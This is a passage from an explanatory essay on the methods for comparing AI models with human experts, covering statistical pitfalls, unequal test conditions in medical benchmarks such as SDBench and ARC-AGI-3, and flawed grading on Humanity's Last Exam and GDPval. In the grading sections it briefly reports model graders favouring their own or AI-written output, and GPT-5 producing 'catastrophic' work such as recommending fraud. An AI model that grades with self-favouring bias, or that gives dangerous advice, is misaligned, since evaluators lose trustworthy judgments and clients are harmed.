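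The evidence that the model beat the other physician is stronger. The model led by 13 cases, and the interval excludes zero even if we treat the two scores as coming from different patients (+2 to +33). Xing may well be right that the gap is real for this pair, but all of these intervals concern two particular doctors, so they can't establish that the model beats internists in general.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't parity

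By the time patients were admitted to hospital, much more information was available and the gap had narrowed. The model scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%, according to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. This commentary says the model's lead over the better physician was not statistically significant, then calls the model "equivalent" at admission. Kristen Panthagani's *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* similarly says there was "no difference" at this stage.

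The data don't support either description. The model was two cases ahead of the better physician, but the simple interval runs from about −10 to +15 points, so the model could be substantially worse than this physician, substantially better, or about the same.

Brodeur and colleagues also treated an inconclusive difference as a tie, which understated their model's result. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The preprint describes this as performing "comparably", but a 20-point lead is hardly comparable performance, and six cases were too few to establish whether the model was better.

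A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two scores are equal. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* compared nine models with groups of physicians on breast cancer questions and found no significant difference between any model and any group. The attending physicians averaged 2.81, while the models ranged from 2.35 to a perfect 3. If "not significantly different" meant "equal", the best and worst models would both be equal to the attending physicians, and so to each other. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studied human ratings of AI output, concludes that inconclusive results often mean the study was too small.

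Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, and the same test can compare AI with human experts. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as "no worse". They then calculate a confidence interval for the new treatment's score minus the old one's. If the interval rules out a shortfall larger than the margin, they can claim non-inferiority. A small study produces a wide interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show, whereas under the "no significant difference" rule a small study makes it easier to claim that the two are equal.

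With a margin of 5 points, o1 would pass against the better physician at triage, where the simple interval starts at about −4, although that interval doesn't show that o1 is superior. It would fail at admission, where the interval starts at −10. This example is only an illustration, because a margin chosen after seeing the results proves little. Any model can pass if the margin is wide enough, so researchers need to justify their choice, for example by how many extra missed diagnoses a hospital could accept.

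Narrower non-inferiority margins require more cases. Suppose a model and a doctor are equally accurate overall, but on a fifth of cases one is right and the other is wrong. A study then needs about 630 cases for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 5 percentage points, or about 160 cases with a margin of 10.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* applied such a test to patients with a type of bleeding around the brain. A ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood flow. The planned analysis found the model non-inferior at all three stages of care. But the model gave probabilities while the specialists chose among four risk categories, and a finer scale can separate patients whom a coarser one groups together. When the researchers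 converted the model's probabilities to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority at the first stage. The result also rests on only two specialists, the same weakness as in the emergency comparison.

Researchers who can't run a large enough study can still acknowledge that limit. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses its 90-question comparison with physicians to describe how hard the questions are, and states that the design can't establish superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

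### Reporting the best of many

All these calculations assume that the researchers chose the model before seeing its score. If they test several and report only the best, its score is probably partly luck. For example, suppose seven models would each get 67% of cases right in the long run, and each is tested on 76 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the top score will average about 74%, even though no model is better than the others. When all seven are tested on the same cases, their errors overlap, so the boost is smaller but still present.

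*AI in the Hot Seat* tested seven models against early-career physicians on emergency heart cases. ChatGPT scored 6.69 points higher than the physicians, with an interval from 0.00 to 13.37, so the difference barely reached significance. Two models did about as well as the physicians, and the other four did significantly worse. Because the study published all seven results, readers can see that a headline saying AI beat the doctors would be based on only one of the models.

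Researchers can be tempted in the same way when choosing settings as when choosing models. AI systems that read mammograms give each image a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes how earlier studies made this choice. One tested three systems and found that the best was more sensitive than the first radiologist to read each image. Another, by McKinney and colleagues, used different cut-offs depending on which group of radiologists the AI was compared with.

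McKinney and colleagues chose the cut-offs on British training data and applied them to a separate American test set, so they could not tune the cut-offs to chance results in the American data. Developers can likewise choose prompts, scaffolds and numbers of attempts on one set of items and report the score on another.

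## Differences in the conditions under which people and models work

A comparison can mislead if the experts and the model worked under different conditions, even if the experts were well chosen and the statistics are sound. Suppose the driving instructors take the theory test from memory, with a minute for each question, while the model has the rule book in its prompt and answers each question ten times. If the model wins, some of its lead may come from the rule book and the extra attempts.

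The conditions that can differ include:

- the information each side has at the start
- the tools and reference works it can use
- how long it can take
- how many attempts it gets, and which of them count
- the interface, meaning how the task reaches the worker and how the worker responds
- the incentives, such as pay for accuracy or pressure to finish quickly
- whether the worker is an individual or a team

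Testing people and models under the same conditions doesn't always make the comparison fair. A ban on textbooks puts a doctor at a greater disadvantage than a model that was trained on many textbooks, and presenting a video game as a grid of numbers would make it harder for a person than for a model.

### How SDBench works

Many tests of medical AI use vignettes, which are written case summaries edited for teaching or testing. A vignette presents the symptoms, examination findings and test results together, so the test-taker never has to decide what to ask. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) adds that step. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025) built it from 304 teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases partly because they are hard.

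Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one case, a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood, and a scan shows cloudy patches in his lungs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or end the case by giving a diagnosis.

A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file, including the answer, and releases findings only on request. It rejects vague requests, so a doctor who wants "blood work" has to name a particular test. It also doesn't interpret results or give hints.

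Doctors and models often ordered tests that the published case never mentioned. At first, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Microsoft's team therefore had it invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without saying that it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

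A second model, the judge, rates how closely the final diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The judge and Microsoft's physicians disagreed on only five of 112 diagnoses.

The cost estimator adds up what the investigation would have cost. Each visit, which can include any number of questions, costs $300. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 list. These estimates are rough, but they show whether a high score came from ordering every test available.

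### The 2025 comparison

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a scaffold that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, and another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth pushes for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

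The human participants were 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 85.5%.

| Condition | Doctors | MAI-DxO at its most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The 56 most recent | All 304 |
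| Opening information | Two or three sentences | The same |
| Outside sources | None allowed | None, beyond what the model learned in training |
| Interface | Text chat with the gatekeeper | Text exchange with the same gatekeeper |
| Pace | No time limit, but a request to finish as many cases as possible | No such request |
| Attempts | One per case | Several, with a final panel choosing the answer |
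| Individual or team | Individual | Simulated panels |

The ban on outside sources was probably the condition that most obviously lowered the doctors' score. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for it, since the original cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. They also wanted to measure what the doctors could do without help from another AI. But in practice, most doctors facing a baffling illness would look things up.

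The request to finish as many cases as possible may also have hurt the doctors' performance. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and completed about 36 each, or roughly seven hours of difficult cases. They never found out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how the gatekeeper worked or which habits lowered their scores.

Other differences between the doctors and the AI systems explain less of the gap than they might seem to. The mismatch in cases probably slightly favoured the doctors, because the AI systems tended to score higher on the 56 recent cases than on all 304. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have relied on memorised answers.

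A budget version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% with investigations that cost about $2,400 per case, compared with an average of $2,963 for the doctors. Higher spending alone therefore does not explain the AI's better performance.

The simulated panel explains little of the gap between the AI and the doctors either. With a short, plain prompt and no panel, o3 scored 78.6%, and its tests cost $7,850 per case. With a single panel and no spending limit, it scored 81.9%, and the cost fell to $4,735. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, scored 49.3% without a panel, higher than the best doctor.

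The panel can still make a large difference in a particular case. In one, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The plain o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

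Microsoft's public account combined the accuracy of one version of MAI-DxO with the lower cost of another. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, more than four times the doctors' rate, and was more cost-effective than physicians. But the version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case, well over twice the doctors' figure. The version that cost less than the doctors scored about 80%, which is still four times their rate.

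### What reference works changed

The final version of the MAI-DxO study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the same day as Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This version relaxes the condition most open to criticism, that doctors work without references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%.

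The new version also adds 325 cases from a database of emergency department visits that led to hospital admission. On these cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and generalist physicians scored 46.8%, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

| Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
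| Journal cases, doctors with references | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| Emergency admissions | 47% | 80% | 33 |

References therefore closed 14 of the 61 points, just under a quarter of the gap. If any doctors found the published case while searching, the gain from legitimate use of references was smaller. The remaining 47 points could reflect other conditions, such as hurry and an unfamiliar interface, as well as a difference in medical knowledge. Conditions are unlikely to explain all of it, because the doctors with references would have to more than double their score to catch up.

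The gap is smaller again on the emergency admissions, who are more typical patients, but at 33 points it is still very large. This comparison uses different cases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any working condition. It does suggest that the rarity of the journal's cases had exaggerated the AI's advantage over generalists.

News reports on one paper also gave two different ratios, depending on whether the doctors in the comparison could use references. The report that quotes the abstract has *up to 4 times* in its title, which fits the comparison with doctors who had no references (83 to 22). KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as doctors who used textbooks and the internet (83 to 36). Both ratios are correct, but the second is more useful to someone deciding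 whether to trust a doctor or the AI, because doctors are normally allowed to look things up.

In tests with newer models, most of the AI's score again came from the underlying model. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives a score of 78.9% for GPT-5 working alone on the journal cases, at about $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO raised the score by about four points and cut the cost by roughly $3,000, but it made little difference to either on the emergency cases. These dollar figures are estimates of what the patient's tests would cost, although the report mistakenly describes them as the cost of running the AI. Running the o3 version of the system cost around 15 cents per case.

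### Missing specialists and healthy patients

Every doctor in the 2025 comparison was a generalist, and the 2026 version again compares the AI with generalists working individually. In ordinary practice, many of these patients would soon see a specialist. For example, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who runs the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis.

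In SDBench, doctors can't refer a patient to a specialist, because they can only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A family doctor who recognised within five minutes that a patient needed a kidney specialist would have done the job well, but would get no credit without also naming the disease. The answer key comes from the published cases, in which the patients' hospitals had far more time and expertise than one generalist in a chat window.

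Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, but they leave open whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams. Their existing data could have partly addressed this question, because the 21 doctors produced 764 diagnoses, or about 14 for each case. Combining the diagnoses for each case, as Barnett and colleagues did with other physicians' lists, would give a fairer human comparison for a simulated panel. But it would not replace specialists, because 14 generalists may all lack the same knowledge.

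The journal cases also include no healthy people and nobody with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there (a false positive). The emergency cases partly fix this by including more common illnesses, but every patient in them was ill enough to be admitted, so people whom doctors examined and sent home are still missing.

Suppose that 1,000 patients at a clinic complain of tiredness and ten of them have a serious disease. An AI system catches nine of the ten, but it also reports a serious disease in 10% of the other 990 patients, so 99 of its 108 alarms are false. On a benchmark that contains only the ten sick patients, the system would score 90%, and the score would not reflect the 99 people who face needless worry and perhaps a biopsy.

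The cases included no healthy patients, which may also have affected the human scores. Primary care doctors see many minor illnesses, so they learn to suspect common causes first and to avoid tests that are unlikely to help. These habits are sensible in a clinic, but they probably lowered the doctors' scores on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty.

### ARC-AGI-3: conditions that count against models

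Test conditions can also make models look worse than they are. When ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading models scored under 1%. Some of its design features favour people.

One difference is how unfinished levels are counted. The human baseline comes from the median finisher on each level, so it excludes everyone who gave up, while a model that fails to finish a level scores zero for it.

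For example, suppose that five of ten people finish a hard level, in 50, 60, 80, 100 and 160 actions, and the baseline is 80. The benchmark squares the ratio of baseline actions to actual actions and caps each score at 100%. The three people who used the fewest actions to finish therefore get 100%, the next gets 64% and the last gets 25%. The five who gave up get zero. The average for all ten people is about 39%, while the official human standard is 100%.

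The designers can reasonably want a standard based on competent play. But a model that scores 60% on this level has done at least as well as the average person, even though "60% of human performance" sounds worse than average.

The interface also matters. A person sees a coloured game on a screen and presses buttons, as in other video games. A language model typically receives each screen as a grid of numbers and replies in text with its next action. Over a long game, its ability to keep track of what it has already tried depends partly on how the scaffold stores earlier turns.

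In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a benchmark run by ARC Prize with the standard setup, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize. Since the model was the same, most of the 30-point difference presumably came from the setup. Such adaptations can, for instance, let a model keep notes or carry its reasoning from one turn to the next.

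The squared scoring may exaggerate the difference. A model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%, the same as a model that played 70% of the levels perfectly and failed the rest. The first model would need much less help to reach 100%.

Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The standard setup lets readers compare models without differences in scaffold quality affecting the results. On that setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which is higher than Astra's score. The adapted setup gives a better idea of what Astra can do with suitable tools. However, the model and scaffold achieved the 100% together, and developers who know a game could include hints about how to play it in the scaffold. Testing on games the developers have never seen is the best protection against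 that.

### Performance and competence

Astra's two scores illustrate the distinction between competence and performance that the psychologist Chaz Firestone draws in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or machine knows or can do. Performance is what they show on a particular occasion, under whatever limits apply then. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the grammar of the language.

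Firestone, who writes mainly about machine vision, suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may call a meaningless pattern an armadillo when a person would just call it a pattern. When researchers make people choose from a list too, people often pick the same label as the machine, which suggests that the difference comes at least partly from the forced choice.

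The *Science* comparison contains a similar case with models. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the journal cases, worse than the older GPT-5. With MAI-DxO it scored nearly 87%, better than GPT-5 with the same help. GPT-5.5 probably scored lower with the plain prompt because that prompt drew out less of its medical knowledge, not because it had less.

Anyone defending a poor result can blame the conditions, so the claim should be tested by changing a specific condition and seeing whether the result changes. Microsoft did this when it gave doctors reference works, and their score rose by 14 points. Nobody has reported a similar test for the time pressure or the unfamiliar chat format, so their effects remain guesses.

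New conditions can also raise a score by adding competence. Doctors can use a textbook to recall things they once knew, but also to look up things they never learned. The 36% is therefore a better measure of how doctors perform with a textbook than of what they already knew.

### Equal or natural conditions

Researchers can give people and models the same conditions or let each work in their usual way. Equal conditions make the cause of a gap easier to find. If both sides have the same opening facts, the same tests and no reference works, these can't explain the gap unless they affect the two sides differently. TasteVal, for example, gave people and models the same coding agent and the same amount of computing time.

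The same rule often affects people and models differently, so researchers can match the written rules fairly easily but find it much harder to match the burden those rules impose. The ban on reference works in SDBench had this uneven effect. TasteVal's shared format was also more awkward for people, who had far more of their proposals rejected.

Testing people under their normal working conditions is better for answering practical questions. A hospital considering MAI-DxO needs to know how it compares with the care patients now get from doctors who can consult textbooks and colleagues and make referrals. A comparison with doctors who can't do these things is of little use to the hospital.

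But a doctor's normal tools now include AI, which complicates testing under natural conditions. Nori and colleagues mention language models among the aids doctors are free to use in practice. If the doctors in a study use them, the study measures what a doctor adds to a model, as AppSci-Bench did with its builders. That is often more useful to know, but it can't support a claim that AI beats doctors working without it. Natural conditions also require new cases, because doctors with normal internet access might find the answers to published ones.

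The right conditions depend on the claim. Equal conditions are reasonable for testing whether a model knows more medicine than a generalist, provided that researchers check how much each restriction hurts each side. Testing whether a model could take over part of a doctor's job requires natural conditions. When a study can test under both conditions, it is better to report both results. The 22% and 36% in *Science* are more informative together than either would be alone.

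Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will be closer to ordinary medical practice. According to Сизов, patients will receive standard care, including specialist consultations and decisions about whether they can safely go home. Those who agree will also use MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study would include the specialists and less seriously ill patients that SDBench lacks. It would not show whether patients do better when doctors follow the AI's advice, because the patients will still receive standard care.

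## How answers are graded

After people and models answer the same questions, researchers can check the answers against a fixed answer key or have experts score them against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer contains. They can also show experts two unlabelled answers and ask which is better. An AI model, called a model grader, can do any of these jobs in place of a person.

| Method | What earns a high grade | Whom it can favour |
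|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Giving the listed answer | Whoever shares the key's mistakes |
| Expert rubric | Covering the listed points | Whoever writes more, or can guess the list |
| Blind preference | Looking better side by side | Whoever presents the work better |
| Model grader | Matching what the grading model has learned to treat as good | Possibly AI systems, especially ones that write like the grader |

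### How wrong keys cap a score

Suppose the answer key for a 50-question driving theory test has five wrong answers because it uses outdated stopping distances. An instructor who knows every current rule will score only 45. A model trained on the same publisher's earlier tests has learned the outdated distances, so it matches all five wrong answers, but it misses three of the other 45 questions. It scores 47 and beats the instructor, although eight of its answers are wrong and all of the instructor's are correct.

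More generally, if a share *e* of the key is wrong, the expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + *s* × *e*

where *a* is how often someone answers correctly when the key is right, and *s* is how often they match the key when it is wrong. A perfect expert has *a* = 1 and *s* = 0, so their score is capped at 1 − *e*. A model can pass the cap only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes. By this reasoning, the 95% that the top model scored on GPQA Diamond means that either no more than about 5% of that key is wrong or the model has picked up some of its errors.

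### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors and described the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tested their questions on several leading models and could submit only those the models failed. The best questions won prizes of up to $5,000.

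Removing the draft questions that models answer correctly keeps the benchmark hard, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, then 190 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model has to make the same mistake as the question's writer to match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

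The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Expert reviewers could have removed these questions, but the exam's organisers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full.

The organisers' own figures are lower. They had students from top US universities solve a sample of 200 questions, then fixed common problems and repeated the exercise on another 200. The estimated disagreement rate was 15.4%. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers discussed each question, and 25% when a single dissenter was enough to flag it. Dissenters were sometimes wrong, for example because they didn't know of a decades-old paper that settled the matter,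 so 18% is probably the better estimate of faulty answers. The rate looks similar in physics, where *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

If about 15% of the answer key is wrong, a person who knew everything would score about 85% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The organisers write that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions of this kind, but their results table lists only models, so readers have no human score affected by the same errors to compare them with.

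The largest correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. It confirmed 668 of the questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain weren't all wrong.

On the corrected benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40% to 48% and GPT-5.2's from 33% to 43%. The gains came mainly from text questions on which the team had changed the problem or the answer. Models' scores on those questions rose from between 8% and 20% to between 43% and 52%. These models had evidently not learned the answer key's mistakes, which had made them look worse than they were. The order of the models on the full benchmark hardly changed, so a faulty key distorts a comparison with a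 fixed expert standard more than it distorts a ranking of models.

Corrections need checking too. Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers as one sign that a question might be faulty. Human experts made the final decisions, but this method could still bias the new answer key towards the answers models tend to give. Some of the experts' decisions are debatable. One question was about a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often proposals would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. The corrected answer is always, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate might well have given the original answer.

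HLE's organisers now consider error reports from the public and plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Any HLE score therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark version.

### Labels that most people reject

Some questions have no correct answer to look up. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 people recruited online. Participants rated each answer option from 0 to 100, and the team checked whether these ratings matched the benchmark's single official answer.

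Participants' judgments matched the official labels 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but only 45% on a task about whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. The official label for one remark in that task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

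A model that scored 90% on this task would have double the human score, and most people would disagree with many of its answers. These participants were not specialists, and some may have read the instructions differently from the benchmark's authors. But if a question asks how a remark comes across and most readers reject the label, it is hard to see what could make the label right.

### Rubrics

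Experts often grade longer answers with a rubric, which makes marking more consistent and allows partial credit. It also gives higher scores to answers that cover more of the listed items. Suppose a learner driver asks what to do when the car skids, and the rubric lists ten items worth one point each. An instructor gives only the three steps that matter, because nobody can remember ten in a skid. A model writes a page that covers nine of the items but includes one dangerous instruction. The model scores nine and the instructor scores three, unless the rubric deducts points for bad advice, as some medical tests do in proportion to the possible harm.

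The judge in Microsoft's SDBench scored only the final diagnosis, which avoided most of this problem. That works when an answer comes down to one claim, but it's of little use for a legal memo or a sales presentation.

### GDPval and blind preference

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares whole pieces of professional work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and estate agents, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides.

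For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, which they ranked. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven. A "wins or ties" rate counts every tie in the model's favor, so a model that wins as often as it loses scores above 50%, by half the share of ties. If ten points of the 47.6% were ties, Claude Opus 4.1 won 37.6% of its comparisons and lost 52.4%, and parity would have been a combined rate of 55%.

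Presentation affected the results. Claude came first overall and did best on layout and appearance, although GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to inspect its files for visual faults, check its work and avoid wordiness, and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. These changes removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by about five points. Because the team made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from length, layout or accuracy.

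Graders can reasonably penalize a report full of black squares, since a client who received it would have good reason to complain. But a model can gain five points on GDPval without knowing any more about law or nursing, so a reader who takes the score as a measure of professional knowledge could be misled in either direction.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who dislikes AI could have recognised such answers and marked them down. The contest doesn't seem to have favoured its host, though, because a competitor's model won.

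Experts often disagreed about which product was better. The team scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the gap between two graders' scores. By this measure, two experts grading the same product agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two people choosing win or loss by coin toss. When new experts reviewed products that had lost for GPT-5, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. Averaging many grades gives a usable overall rate, but one grade on one task is weak evidence.

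GDPval's tasks are also better specified than most office work, because the request contains everything the worker needs. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out more of the context.

The estimated time savings also depend on the grades, which determine how much work an expert has to redo. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took nearly seven hours on average. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and redoes those that fall short, the speedup drops to a factor of 1.12.

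### When a model does the grading

Each comparison takes an hour of expert time, which is expensive, so OpenAI also trained a model grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. But the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output, and still recommend human graders.

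Model graders do much better when they only have to match an answer to a known one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used one to decide whether a reported security flaw was the same as a documented flaw. The grader agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 randomly sampled reports and wrongly rejected the other two. HLE's grader is similarly instructed to compare the answer with the key and not to solve the problem itself, so it applies the key reliably even where the key is wrong.

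Judging quality is harder, because the grader has to decide what counts as good. In a recent Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' manuscripts before they go to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews of these papers. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper, once with the experts' guidelines and once with a custom prompt and web search.

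GPT-5.5 compared each pair of human and AI reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the AI review won all 132 decided comparisons. In the other two pairs, the choice changed with the order. One figure in the paper, however, appears to show 134 wins out of 134. When GPT-5.5 judged the reviews separately on areas such as methods and communication, King and Worthington found the AI review ahead in at least 87% of pairs in every area.

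Choosing a judge from a different company reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing, but not the risk that AI models prefer AI writing in general. King and Worthington cite evidence of this broader preference, and evidence that overall quality scores can be too generous to AI reviews that are fluent but generic. To test how much style mattered, they reworded the human reviews to sound like Claude's. They also checked the claims in both sets of reviews against the manuscripts. About 5% of the assessments of AI claims judged the claim incorrect, compared with 16% for human claims. This is good evidence that the AI reviews weren't just better written, although claims that nobody could verify didn't count as errors, which favours vague reviews.

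People also judged the reviews, but less thoroughly than readers might assume from the headline numbers. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the human review of their paper as high or very high quality. The authors did not rate the AI reviews, so their ratings are evidence that the human reviews were strong but can't be used to compare them with the AI's. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of human and AI reviews without knowing which was which, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

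The editors preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements, compared with 99% for GPT-5.5. The gap is consistent with GPT-5.5 somewhat overrating AI writing, but with so few judgements it could easily be chance. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but often not whether it was true. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 was given the manuscripts in a later check, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

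Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports further objections from other academics: few of the papers were qualitative, the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and a language model chose the dimensions used to compare the reviews. The last objection matters most for grading, because an AI-written rubric may list what AI reviewers tend to cover. It applies less to the overall rankings and not at all to the check for false claims.

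The study makes a strong case that Claude's reviews were at least as good as the experts' as written feedback, and the human and model graders both favored Claude. Claude's perfect record is much less certain than its overall advantage. Nobody measured whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI's comments. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a "limited demonstration" that leaves the decision about what to publish with an accountable editor.

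### What an average hides

All four methods usually end in an average, in which small improvements on many tasks can outweigh disasters on a few. Suppose one adviser scores 8 out of 10 on each of 100 cases. Another scores 9 on 98 cases and 0 on the other two, where the advice would have ruined the client. The second adviser has the higher average, 8.8 to 8. But if each of the 98 better answers is worth an extra $200 to a client and each disaster costs $20,000, the second adviser's clients gain $19,600 in total and lose $40,000.

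A preference test loses even more information, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses. OpenAI asked experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses on GDPval were. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as giving a false diagnosis or recommending fraud.

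GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, so it made at most about 18 catastrophic mistakes per 1,000 tasks. It is unknown whether the professionals made fewer, because the experts did not rate the professionals' losing work in the same way. The rate would also be hard to measure with 220 tasks, because a worker who makes a catastrophic mistake once in 200 tasks on average has about a one in three chance of making none in 220.

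## Whether the test questions reward statistical patterns

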